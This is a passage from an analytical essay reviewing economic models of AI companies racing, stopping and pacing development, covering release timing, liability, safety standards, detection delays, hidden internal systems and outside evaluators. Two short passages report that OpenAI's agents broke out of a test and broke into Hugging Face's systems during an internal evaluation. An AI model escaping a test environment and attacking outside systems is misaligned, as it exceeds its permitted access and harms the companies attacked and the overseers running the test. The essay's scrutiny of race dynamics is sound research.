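Liability alone does not remove the incentive to release early. Choi and colleagues calculate that a firm's incentives match society's when its liability is D/(1 + C), where D is here the total harm from an accident and C is what consumers gain for each unit of profit. If consumers gain twice as much as the firm, the firm should pay a third of the harm, because it receives only a third of the benefit. This liability is enough for a monopolist. Two rivals who faced it would make the right choice if they decided together, but each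 would still gain by getting ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest reducing first-mover advantage, for example by supporting models that anyone can download, and encouraging a wider range of technical approaches. Where that is not enough, they see a case for regulating releases directly.

The model has only two periods, so a firm cannot draw conclusions from its rival's hesitation, as it could in a longer race. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that when firms keep their test results private, each worries that the other has held back because of bad news, and both invest later to gather more evidence. They warn that blanket disclosure policies can backfire, especially when competition is severe. A rule that made AI companies publish all their safety tests could remove one of their reasons to hesitate.

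The results of Choi and colleagues apply better to faulty products than to extinction. If a firm could not withdraw an unsafe system, or nobody survived to learn from the accident, an early release would have no value as an experiment, and the only reason left in the model to release early would be the reward for coming first.

### Standards, delays, promises and taxes

Qi uses the example with release dates of 2.40 and 0.38 to compare four policies. Releasing a system of quality q causes harm of (1 − q)², and welfare is the discounted value of the systems to users minus the discounted harm. A planner would have the firms release at 2.64. The delay in the table is 0.19, half of 0.38.

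| Policy | Release date | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| Mandatory delay of 0.19 | 0.38 | −1.144 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| Binding commitments | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.705 |

The standard forbids any release before quality reaches 0.93. By then both firms have passed the date they would have chosen without rivals, so waiting longer only loses them money, and they release as soon as they are allowed to. A tax makes firms pay for the harm but doesn't remove the reward for releasing first, so it closes only 54% of the welfare gap. Commitments that firms cannot break work almost as well as the standard, but breakable ones have no effect. Qi gives the example of Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping would not help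 anyone if rivals carried on.

The mandatory delay makes outcomes worse in the table because a firm must stop improving its system once it declares it finished, then wait a fixed time before release. According to Qi, firms then race to declare first. To release at 0.38 after a wait of 0.19, a firm has to freeze its system at 0.19, so the public gets a system of quality 0.17 instead of 0.32 on the same date. If quality also changes unpredictably, freezing the system early does further damage because the firm can no longer respond to a setback.

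Qi's equations do not support this result. A delay that applies to both firms postpones the leader's and the follower's revenue by the same amount, so it multiplies both payoffs by the same factor, which cancels. Each firm is then indifferent between leading and following at the same stage of development as before. Firms would freeze their systems at 0.38 and release them at 0.57, with no loss of quality. By the paper's measure, welfare would rise very slightly, to −0.576, because the harm would come later.

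The model contains no release deadline set by anything outside the rule. If it did, delay could still lower quality. For example, a firm that wants to win a large contract in December and faces a three-month review would have to stop improving its system in September.

Qi also wrongly has both firms releasing at 0.38 when there is no policy. Each would then get half the market, worth 0.153, but either could get 0.215 by following later. The equilibrium should have one firm releasing at 0.38 and the other at 2.40, so the welfare figures for no policy, the delay and the tax are wrong even on the model's assumptions. The model therefore doesn't predict the cluster of major releases in November 2025, which Qi presents as striking confirmation. The finding that more competitors bring earlier releases depends on the assumption that the first firm keeps 70% of the market however many rivals share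 the rest.

The comparison also assumes that a better system is always a safer one. This is why a firm without rivals does nearly as well as the planner, even though it ignores the harm entirely. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes with each month of work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the danger comes from capability getting ahead of safety, and a standard that rewarded capability could increase that danger.

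The preprint, which Qi labels preliminary and incomplete, clearly illustrates preemption and gives a sound argument that a high enough standard can stop it, but it is not good evidence against waiting periods. A regulator worried about freezing systems too early could let firms keep improving them during the review, and Qi agrees that a delay would then raise quality.

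## When rivals stop for good

A firm that expects its rival to deploy regardless has little reason to wait. But a firm that stops may lead its rival to stop too, if the rival notices and would also rather stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks in *Racing to Ruin* and ask how far two such firms would go without an agreement.

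In the model, both firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped can never restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever. The hazard of this disaster depends only on the frontier, which is the technology level of the more advanced firm. Once both have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. All the risk is therefore transition risk, meaning that it comes from advancing to new levels of technology, as if reaching some unknown level would trigger the disaster.

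### When going further stops paying

Suppose the rival has already stopped. The remaining firm earns a profit of π a year, so stopping now is worth π/r, where r is the discount rate. If it continues for a short time dt instead, its yearly profit grows by π′dt, which is worth π′dt/r. But with probability λdt it loses everything, an expected loss of λdt × π/r. It should continue as long as the gain is larger, which means

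π′/π > λ

The discount rate cancels. What remains is a comparison between the proportional gain in profit from more technology and the hazard.

Let profit be exp(αx − βy), where x is the firm's own technology and y is its rival's, and let the hazard be κx, where x is the level of the firm still advancing. More technology then always raises profit at the proportional rate α, so the firm stops when κx reaches α, at

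x = α/κ

If α is 2 and κ is 0.5, it stops at 4 units.

The area under the hazard curve between 0 and 4 is also 4, so the chance of reaching this stopping point without a disaster is exp(−4), or about 2%. The firm accepts these odds because its profit would grow about 3,000-fold on the way. A firm with no rivals would make the same choice, since it counts a disaster only as the loss of its own profits.

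The stopping point doesn't depend on β, the harm from a rival's progress, because that harm lowers profit by the same proportion whatever the firm's own level. But if the firms could bind themselves to stop at the same level, they would count only the net gain from advancing together, α − β. With β at 1, they would stop at 2 units instead of 4, and the chance of disaster would be 63% instead of 98%.

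### Two firms that can see each other

With most kinds of profit, a rival's position affects the gain from going further. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms divide a market, and a lead of one unit of technology is enough to take 88% of it. The proportional gain from more technology is 0.1 plus twice the rival's market share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by about 50% with each unit of technology.

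A firm whose rival never advanced, which Fudenberg and Koh call a monopolist, would soon have most of the market and little left to gain. It would stop at 1.1 units, with a 24% chance of disaster on the way. Two firms that are level each have half the market, so the gain from pulling ahead is 1.1, and the hazard doesn't reach that value until 4.3 units. A firm would stop there if it always assumed that its rival would advance no further, and the chance of disaster by then is 89%.

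If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the frontier must end up between these two points. It cannot pass the upper one, 4.3 units, because from there a firm would gain too little by advancing to justify the risk, even if its rival had stopped. So if both firms are still advancing at 4.3 units and one stops, the other will stop too. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the danger immediately by stopping. It prefers this to continuing, which is worth even less if its rival also advances.

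The lower limit depends on the assumption that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's proportional gain from advancing. Under this assumption, the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist, so it goes at least as far. The firms also cannot both stop before the monopolist's stopping point, because each would do better to let the other stop and then continue alone.

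In some equilibria both firms stop together at the upper limit, and in others they stop at different levels below it. A firm may choose to stop first because this makes its rival stop earlier too. If one firm in the example stops at 3 units, the other soon has so much of the market that it stops at about 3.4. The first firm permanently gives up the lead, but by the model's formulas it still does better than by racing to 4.3, because both firms are more likely to survive.

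In Tan's deployment game, a worse catastrophe deterred nobody. Here stopping can end the danger, so a higher hazard makes firms stop sooner.

### Why each firm wants to stop second

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The detection rate is ω (omega), so the average delay is 1/ω. A firm that stops first makes no further progress, but its rival keeps advancing until it notices the stop, and the danger continues until then.

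Fudenberg and Koh work this out for a race that has already passed the upper limit, so that each firm wants to stop if the other does. The hazard is constant at λ = 1, with α at 0.5, β at 0.25 and r at 0.1. Taking the unit of time as a year, racing brings disaster within a year with probability 63%. A profit that grows at rate g under this hazard is worth 1/(r + λ − g) times its current level, which gives these values:

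| What happens | Value |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| One firm stops and the other never notices | 0.74 for the firm that stopped |

Stopping first is worth 0.74 plus a fraction ω/(ω + r + λ + β) of the difference between 0.74 and 10. This is more than the value of racing forever only if

ω > rα/(λ − α + β)

which here is 1/15. If detection takes more than 15 years on average, racing forever sustains itself. Neither firm gains by stopping alone, although both would be far better off if both stopped. Stopping together is still an equilibrium too, so slow detection makes endless racing possible but not inevitable.

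Almost any monitoring would detect that a firm has stopped in less than 15 years. If detection did take 15 years on average, a firm that stopped would face a 94% chance of disaster before its rival noticed. It would still stop, because racing on would make disaster certain. With an average delay of one month, the chance falls to about 8%.

With faster detection, both firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium, but each would still prefer to stop second. When the average detection delay is a month, stopping first is worth 9.06 to a firm. Continuing until it sees that its rival has stopped is worth 9.60, because the firm gains about a month's lead. The result is a war of attrition, in which waiting hurts both firms but each hopes the other will stop first.

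The firms cannot wait long, because the reward for going second is only 0.54, and another month of racing together reduces each firm's payoff by about 0.6. As detection gets faster, the reward shrinks in proportion to the delay, while the loss from each day of racing stays the same. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot of the upper limit is at most of the same order as the average delay.

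An overshoot "of the same order" as the detection delay can still be many times longer. With these numbers, if detection takes one day on average, their formula guarantees only that the expected overshoot is at most about 15 days. That is a worst case across all equilibria, and the true figure may be much lower.

### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival is rational and will stop once it knows the danger is over. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops. Each firm knows its own type but not its rival's. A firm's worst outcome in the table above is to stop when its rival never does, because the danger remains and the firm falls behind.

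With an average delay of two years and the other numbers unchanged, the results depend on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Rational firms race forever in every equilibrium, and disaster is certain |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may all stop at once, or all race forever |
| Above 17% | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and rational firms can all stop at once |

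In the middle region, a firm will stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same moment, but it won't stop first. This is a stag hunt in which each firm also fears that its rival may be incapable of cooperating.

In the top region, going first is worth the risk. Two rational firms may still hold out against each other, but the chance that they do so forever is limited. If one rational firm were likely to hold out forever, a rational rival would see that waiting was hopeless and go first. The chance is at most (0.21/r)², where 0.21 is the odds needed for going first and r is the odds that each firm gives to its rival being rational. The ratio is squared because both firms have to hold out. If each firm thinks its rival is equally likely to be rational or not, r is 1 and the chance is at most about 4%.

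These requirements look low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. In a less extreme case, the hazard is 10% a year, α is 0.09, β is 0.05 and r is still 0.1. Under the same formulas, a firm will then stop first only if it thinks its rival is at least 38% likely to be rational, even if the rival would notice the stop immediately.

The regions describe how rational firms behave, not how safe the world is. Disaster is certain if even one firm never stops. If each firm really is rational with probability one half, there is a 75% chance that at least one never stops.

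A rational rival can also look like this type. Suppose one firm in the first example thinks the danger rises half as fast, so that κ is 0.25 instead of 0.5. It would plan to stop at 8 units instead of 4. A competitor that had already stopped at 4 would see only that this firm refused to stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that everyone knows the hazard, so disagreement about the danger enters their model only indirectly, as a lack of trust.

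### How faster detection can do harm

Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also helps a firm that breaks an understanding to stop together by waiting to see whether the other has stopped, because the firm loses little by waiting if proof comes quickly.

Write W for the value of waiting for proof when the rival has in fact stopped. If the rival is rational, a firm that waits gets W instead of 10. If the rival never stops, waiting means racing on, which is worth 1.18 instead of the 0.74 from stopping. Stopping together is therefore an equilibrium only if

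odds that the rival is rational × (10 − W) ≥ 1.18 − 0.74

As detection gets faster, W rises towards 10 and the left side shrinks, so the firms need more trust to stop together.

The next table gives the expected value of each choice when the hazard is again 1 a year and each firm thinks the other has about an 8% chance of being rational. The values for stopping together and waiting for proof assume that a rational rival stops at once, while the value for stopping first assumes that it continues until it notices the other firm has stopped.

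| Average delay | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a four-year delay, stopping together is better than waiting for proof, so an early stop is possible. With a one-year delay, each firm would rather wait for proof and neither wants to go first, so both race forever. With a three-month delay, going first is better than racing forever, so one firm can stop and a rational rival will follow. In this example, early stopping is impossible when the average delay is between about seven months and about 2.3 years.

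In issue 468 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, Clark draws the lesson "trust, but verify" from *Racing to Ruin* and compares the problem to nuclear arms control. The advice is sound if verification is fast enough. But the model implies that a modest improvement in monitoring can be worse than no improvement, because it may remove the reason to stop together without making it worthwhile to stop first.

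This may not matter often. If an 8% chance of rationality were accurate, both firms would be rational less than 1% of the time, and disaster would be nearly certain however fast detection was. The harm is serious only when firms are much more likely to be rational than their rivals believe, which is possible between competitors that distrust each other. In the case with a 10% hazard, the problem arises only when each firm thinks the other is between 78% and 87% likely to be rational. At 80%, the harmful detection delays run from about 4.5 to 15 years, far longer than the delay under a monitoring system that worked within months.

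### More firms, lasting danger and restarts

The upper limit on the frontier still holds with more than two firms if each firm sees immediately when another stops. When one of five stops, the other four face the same choice, and so on down to the last firm, which has no reason to continue. Fudenberg and Koh don't extend the results on delay and trust to larger groups, and trust would probably be harder to establish in them. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of being rational, the chance that five rivals are all rational is only 59%.

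In an extension, the hazard also rises with the number of firms still advancing. The upper limit then depends only on the hazard from a single active firm, because the last firm to stop is advancing alone. If a second active firm doubled the hazard in the first example, the upper limit would still be 4 units, but the area under the hazard curve up to that point would be 8 instead of 4.

The assumption that danger ends when development stops is more important, because it leaves out state risk. In Gan's full-speed scenario, for example, half the hazard comes from having existing systems in use, which stopping development doesn't remove. *Racing to Ruin* includes a version in which the hazard stays at its highest level forever. A lone firm that has reached some level then gains by going slightly further only while

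π′/π > λ′/(r + λ)

where λ′ is the speed at which the hazard rises with technology. The existing danger now counts against stopping, because the firm has to live with it either way.

Lasting danger can make firms stop earlier or not at all. Suppose the hazard doubles with every 0.7 units of technology and α is 0.5. If the danger ends with development, the firm stops when the hazard reaches 0.5. If the danger lasts, the firm stops at 0.1 to avoid making a permanent problem worse. But in the first example, where the hazard rises linearly, a firm with a discount rate of 0.1 would never stop, because each step adds less and less to a danger it already faces. Fudenberg and Koh exclude such cases by assumption when they prove that the frontier has an upper limit. Even when firms stop, a lasting hazard makes disaster certain eventually unless something else lowers it.

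The assumption that a firm that stops can never restart is the hardest one to apply to AI companies. Fudenberg and Koh defend it by saying that a firm may find it too expensive to rebuild the teams and infrastructure it gave up. That could be true of a company that dismissed its researchers and sold its chips, but a company that announced a pause would probably keep both.

When stopping is irreversible, a firm that stops cannot later overtake its rival, which reassures the rival. But irreversibility also makes stopping first much more dangerous, because the firm cannot resume if the rival fails to follow. If firms could restart, stopping first would be less risky, but neither could be sure that the other's pause would last. Fudenberg and Koh allow restarts in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that computing power keeps growing while development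 is paused, so a rival that secretly restarts can catch up faster the longer the pause has lasted.

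## When rivals can slow down and speed up again

In 2026, AI companies and their employees proposed that developers slow down while safety work caught up, after which they could speed up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would do this without a government forcing them.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They turned to the government because competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers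 want governments ready to slow AI progress*). Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned slowdown to a panicked one (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei argued for acting now because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test during the summer and attacked other companies' systems. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*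 (2026) that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Later that month, several of their leaders signed an accord with President Trump that AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary.

At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would make some of these steps compulsory. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, the law would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train the next ones, and would let the government halt development of a model too powerful to contain. Amodei still opposed a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

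David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would protect the firms they were supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes a post in which Sacks argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but start-ups cannot. Representative Greg Casar thought the plan too weak and wanted to ban AI that people cannot control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Sacks had also objected in September that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) discusses in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*.

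### A race with an adjustable speed

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm can change its speed at any time and keeps its capability while paused. Danger arises only while the more capable firm is above the safety threshold, which rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. The threshold could represent the state of alignment research or society's preparedness.

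As in the example from *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's profit is exp(αx − βy), where x is its own capability and y is its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh first study strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the current level of safety. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a pair of such strategies in which neither firm could gain by changing its own, whatever has happened so far. They compare two pairs:

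- **Racing.** Both firms always advance at full speed.
- **Pacing.** Firms that are level race up to the safety threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they race. A firm that is behind races until it draws level. A firm that is ahead chooses the most profitable moment to slow down and let the other catch up, which may be immediately or never.

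The pacing strategy already includes a mild threat. If a firm pulls ahead, its rival becomes a follower and races, so the leader cannot keep extending its lead.

### Low, medium and high danger

Suppose the firms are level on the safety threshold and the hazard above it is a constant λ. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without danger. If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard threatens them. As multiples of current profit, the two paths are worth

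P = 1/[r − g(α − β)] for pacing

R = 1/[r − (α − β) + λ] for racing

where r is the discount rate. Pacing is worth more when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth that the firms would get by racing together.

A firm considering whether to slow down alone needs a stronger reason. Its rival will advance anyway, so by slowing from 1 to g it gives up the growth from its own progress, (1 − g)α. If it is ahead, it also escapes the hazard until its rival catches up. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α. These two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions:

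| Hazard | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | An equilibrium | Firms cannot pace forever from a level start on the threshold |
| Between the cutoffs | An equilibrium | An equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | An equilibrium |

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

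Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. Pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.400 and racing is worth 1/2.9 = 0.345, so both firms prefer pacing, but either outcome is an equilibrium. With a constant hazard, racing has a 59% chance of causing disaster within one unit of time, while pacing carries no risk. Yet pacing is worth only 16% more to the firms, because they discount the future heavily and lose only their own profits in a disaster.

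Faster safety research helps because firms then have to give up less growth to stay safe. With the other numbers unchanged, only racing, of the two, is an equilibrium if g is below 0.1, and only pacing is if g is above 0.55. A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does a lower discount rate, if the hazard rises with distance. But when the hazard rises linearly from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

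The low-danger region can still be dangerous for people outside the firms. A discount rate of 3 is too high for a single year, so suppose that one unit of time is thirty years, which makes the rate 10% a year. The lower cutoff is then about 1.7% a year. At a hazard of 1.5% a year, both firms would race, even though racing would give a 53% chance of disaster within fifty years. A binding rule could help, but a voluntary agreement to pace forever would fail even with perfect monitoring, because each firm would do better by racing.

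### Why slowing down alone fails

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual description of the companies' problem. It is accurate for the worked case if each firm has to choose once, without being able to respond later. Starting level on the threshold, with a constant hazard of 0.9, the firms would get these payoffs:

| | B paces forever | B races forever |
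|---|---|---|
| **A paces forever** | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| **A races forever** | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

If B races, A cannot make the world safer by pacing, because B has already pushed the frontier above the threshold. A still faces the full hazard and falls behind.

A firm with a lead can do a little more. Suppose it is on the threshold and its rival is 0.1 units of capability behind. If the leader slows to speed g, nobody is in danger for the next 0.2 units of time, while the rival catches up. What the rival does then determines whether this was worthwhile:

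| Leader's choice | What the rival does after drawing level | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Race immediately | It never draws level | 0.345 |
| Slow down | It keeps racing, and the leader races again | 0.340 |
| Slow down | It paces alongside the leader | 0.370 |

Against a rival that always races, a leader that slows down temporarily gives up its advantage for a short period of safety. At a hazard of 0.9, this is slightly worse than racing. At a hazard of 1.2, slowing down is worth 0.322 and racing 0.313, so the leader would slow down even if it expected the rival to keep racing. This is why racing stops being an equilibrium above the upper cutoff.

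### How the threat of a race can prevent one

The prisoner's dilemma in the first table depends on A racing while B keeps pacing. If B can see what A is doing and responds immediately by racing too, A gets 0.345 instead of 0.417. Since pacing is worth 0.400, A has no reason to race.

Fudenberg and Koh call this threat a grim trigger, which can also sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They prove that it can sustain permanent pacing if the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff and each firm does at least as well when both pace as when both race. The threat is credible because once one firm is certain to race, the other does best by racing too.

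Sacks's September objection is therefore partly right. In the middle region, companies can slow down without permission and without earning less than if they all raced. But each will slow down only if it expects the others to do the same, as in a stag hunt. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which he said would help establish "common knowledge" of the possible need for coordination. Public statements and voluntary accords could matter a great deal in the middle region, since they might change what each firm expects the others to do. They would matter much less below the lower cutoff, where each firm would rather race than pace together.

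A compulsory wait between models would not depend on expectations, but it might not be long enough. Suppose developers need four months to produce a new generation and can do nothing useful during the wait. A delay of 60 to 90 days would cut their speed to about 57% to 67% of the maximum. In the worked case safety advances at 50% of the maximum, so the firms would still move above the threshold. If the hazard there is constant, they would be in as much danger as if they had raced. A partial slowdown would help more if the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, because the firms would reach the most dangerous levels later.

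The firms' starting point also matters. If two level firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause before they can pace safely, and during the pause they earn no growth and remain in danger. In the worked case with constant hazard, the pause is worthwhile only if they are less than about 0.06 units above the threshold, a gap that safety work could close in 0.12 units of time. If they are further above it, both prefer racing to a joint pause. This is a serious limit, since Amodei's reason for slowing down is that safety work needs time to catch up.

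Cooperation can benefit the firms and still leave the public in danger. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which sufficiently patient firms take turns developing above the threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing. This equilibrium requires the sum of the discount rate and the hazard to be less than α, which is not true in the worked case.

### What hidden systems do to an agreement

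So far, each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately, but real companies can keep new systems internal. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call and added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from public deployment. If research continues at full speed internally, a firm may find out too late that its rival has stopped pacing.

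In Fudenberg and Koh's extension, a new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag L and produces neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly starts racing can gain a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but it can never close the gap because both firms have the same top speed.

With a constant hazard, secret racing is worth

B(L) = 1/a − (1/a − 1/b) exp(−aL)

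where a = r − α + βg + λ applies while the rival is still pacing, and b = r − α + β + λ applies once both are racing. In the worked case, a is 2.4 and b is 2.9, so

B(L) = 0.417 − 0.072 exp(−2.4L)

B(L) rises from 0.345 with no lag, the value of racing together, to 0.417 with an endless lag, the value of racing while the other firm paces forever. The agreement holds as long as B(L) is no more than 0.400, the value of pacing, so the maximum lag is about 0.61 units of time. By then, a secret racer would have a lead of about 0.30 units and would earn about 36% more than if its rival were level.

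The maximum lag is longer when the danger is greater:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which firms can pace |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

At a hazard of 1 or more, even a firm that nobody could ever catch would gain nothing by racing. But joint racing is a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so firms that could pace will do so only if they expect each other to pace.

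If one unit of time is thirty years, the figure of 0.61 means a lag of about 18 years, far longer than any company could hide a system. Secrecy matters more when a lead takes customers away from the rival. Suppose instead that firms discount at 10% a year, the hazard is also 10% a year, g is still 0.5, α is 3 and β is 2.95. A year of full-speed development would then multiply a firm's own profit by 20 and divide its rival's by 19. The longest lag that allows pacing would be just under six months. Amodei describes American AI companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so an undetected lead of that length would be valuable.

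### Evaluators inside the companies

A firm in this position can benefit from letting others watch it, because a rival that can detect hidden progress early has less reason to fear a secret race and more reason to keep pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten or eliminate the lag. Amodei likewise calls the use of such evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees.

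In the model, evaluators help only if the rival learns what they find. A team that reported privately to the company's own board might improve safety in other ways but would not reassure a rival. The evaluators don't have to publish trade secrets, since the rival mainly needs to know whether the firm has kept to the agreed speed. They also don't have to eliminate the lag. In the worked case, cutting it from 1 to 0.5 makes pacing possible, and cutting it further to zero adds little if the firms already trust each other to pace.

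Access may be harder to get in practice. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Anthropic has started working with such evaluators and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property. If the companies withhold their most capable internal systems, the lag may hardly change.

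The model also understates the importance of looking inside companies, because it treats internal systems as harmless. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal evaluation that included an unreleased model, according to The Decoder. If internal systems are dangerous, a company that races in secret takes on danger before it earns any reward, which should make secret racing less tempting. But even firms that keep the agreement may be unsafe. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing with a lag, only the deployed systems stay on the safety threshold. The internal ones are always gL ahead of it, which is about 0.30 units at the longest lag in the worked case.

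### Why danger restrains these rivals

In Tan's deployment game, a worse catastrophe did not make either player more willing to wait. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives the same result if the rival always races and the firms start level on the threshold. At a hazard of 0.9, firm A gets 0.345 by racing and 0.256 by pacing forever. At ten times that hazard, it gets 0.091 by racing and 0.083 by pacing. Racing is still better because A's restraint does not reduce the danger.

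The risk of disaster restrains the firms when each can influence what the other does. If A falls behind, B becomes the leader and controls how far the frontier advances. B would lose its own future profits in a disaster, so it has a reason to slow down even if it doesn't care about A. Fudenberg and Koh use this to calculate a minimum payoff that a firm can secure by pausing and relying on its rival's wish to avoid disaster. No equilibrium can leave a firm with less, so the minimum limits how likely disaster can be by any given date. Their proof requires safety to advance at more than half the maximum speed and the discount rate to be above α.

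The comparison is complicated because Tan makes the catastrophe more severe, while Fudenberg and Koh make it more likely and keep the firms' loss fixed at their future profits. But Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society, so the main difference is whether a rival can respond to restraint. Tan's assumption seems to fit a single final launch better, since there may be no time to respond afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh's is better suited to the gradual development before it. The same companies could restrain each other for years and then face Tan's problem at the final launch.

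Transparency also helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms learn about each other's progress while they can still react, so a firm expects to lose from breaking the agreement. In the one-off race of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, transparency could lead closely matched teams to cut their safety. Faster detection never makes pacing harder, although it sometimes prevented an early stop when stopping was irreversible and firms doubted each other's rationality.

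The danger in the one-off race could still occur in practice. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm knows how its rival will respond, so no firm panics when it learns that a competitor is close. An evaluator could reduce this risk by certifying that each firm has stayed within an agreed limit without announcing which one is ahead.

### Other developers, unknown risks and the pace of safety research

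The agreement in the model covers everyone who can reach the frontier. A third developer that always raced would eventually push the frontier above the threshold, and the first two would then lose their reason to pace. If those two started six months ahead and safety advanced at half speed, they could pace for a year before the outsider caught up. Amodei's proposal to restrict China's access to advanced chips, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, could lengthen such a lead, but it would not make the outsider stop racing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though each side would then have to control all its own developers.

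The model also cannot settle the argument over regulatory capture, because it has only two firms and no start-ups that could enter or be kept out by regulation. Its assumptions rule out a simpler commercial motive for slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so without danger both firms would earn more by racing than by pacing. If β were larger, each firm's progress would hurt its rival more than it helped the firm, and both would gain from a slowdown even if AI were harmless. A call from company leaders to slow down is therefore weak evidence about danger unless we know how competition affects their profits.

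Both firms also have to agree on the risk. Suppose that in the worked case one firm thinks the hazard is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.4. The second firm values racing together at 0.417, more than the 0.400 from pacing, so it will not keep the agreement. Pacing also carries zero risk in the model only if the firms know where the safety threshold is, which nobody can yet measure. With a constant hazard, two firms that overestimated safety even slightly would face the full hazard of 0.9 while believing that they were pacing safely.

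Finally, the model leaves out the firms' influence on safety progress. They could fund more safety research, but since it would protect both firms, each would have a reason to let the other pay. Safety research may also need capable systems to study. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time could not deceive people or act as agents in the world, while researchers can learn a great deal from current models. If so, g depends on the level of capability, and a slowdown is most valuable when systems are capable enough to be useful to study but not yet too dangerous to keep running.

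## How people behave in race experiments and simulated populations

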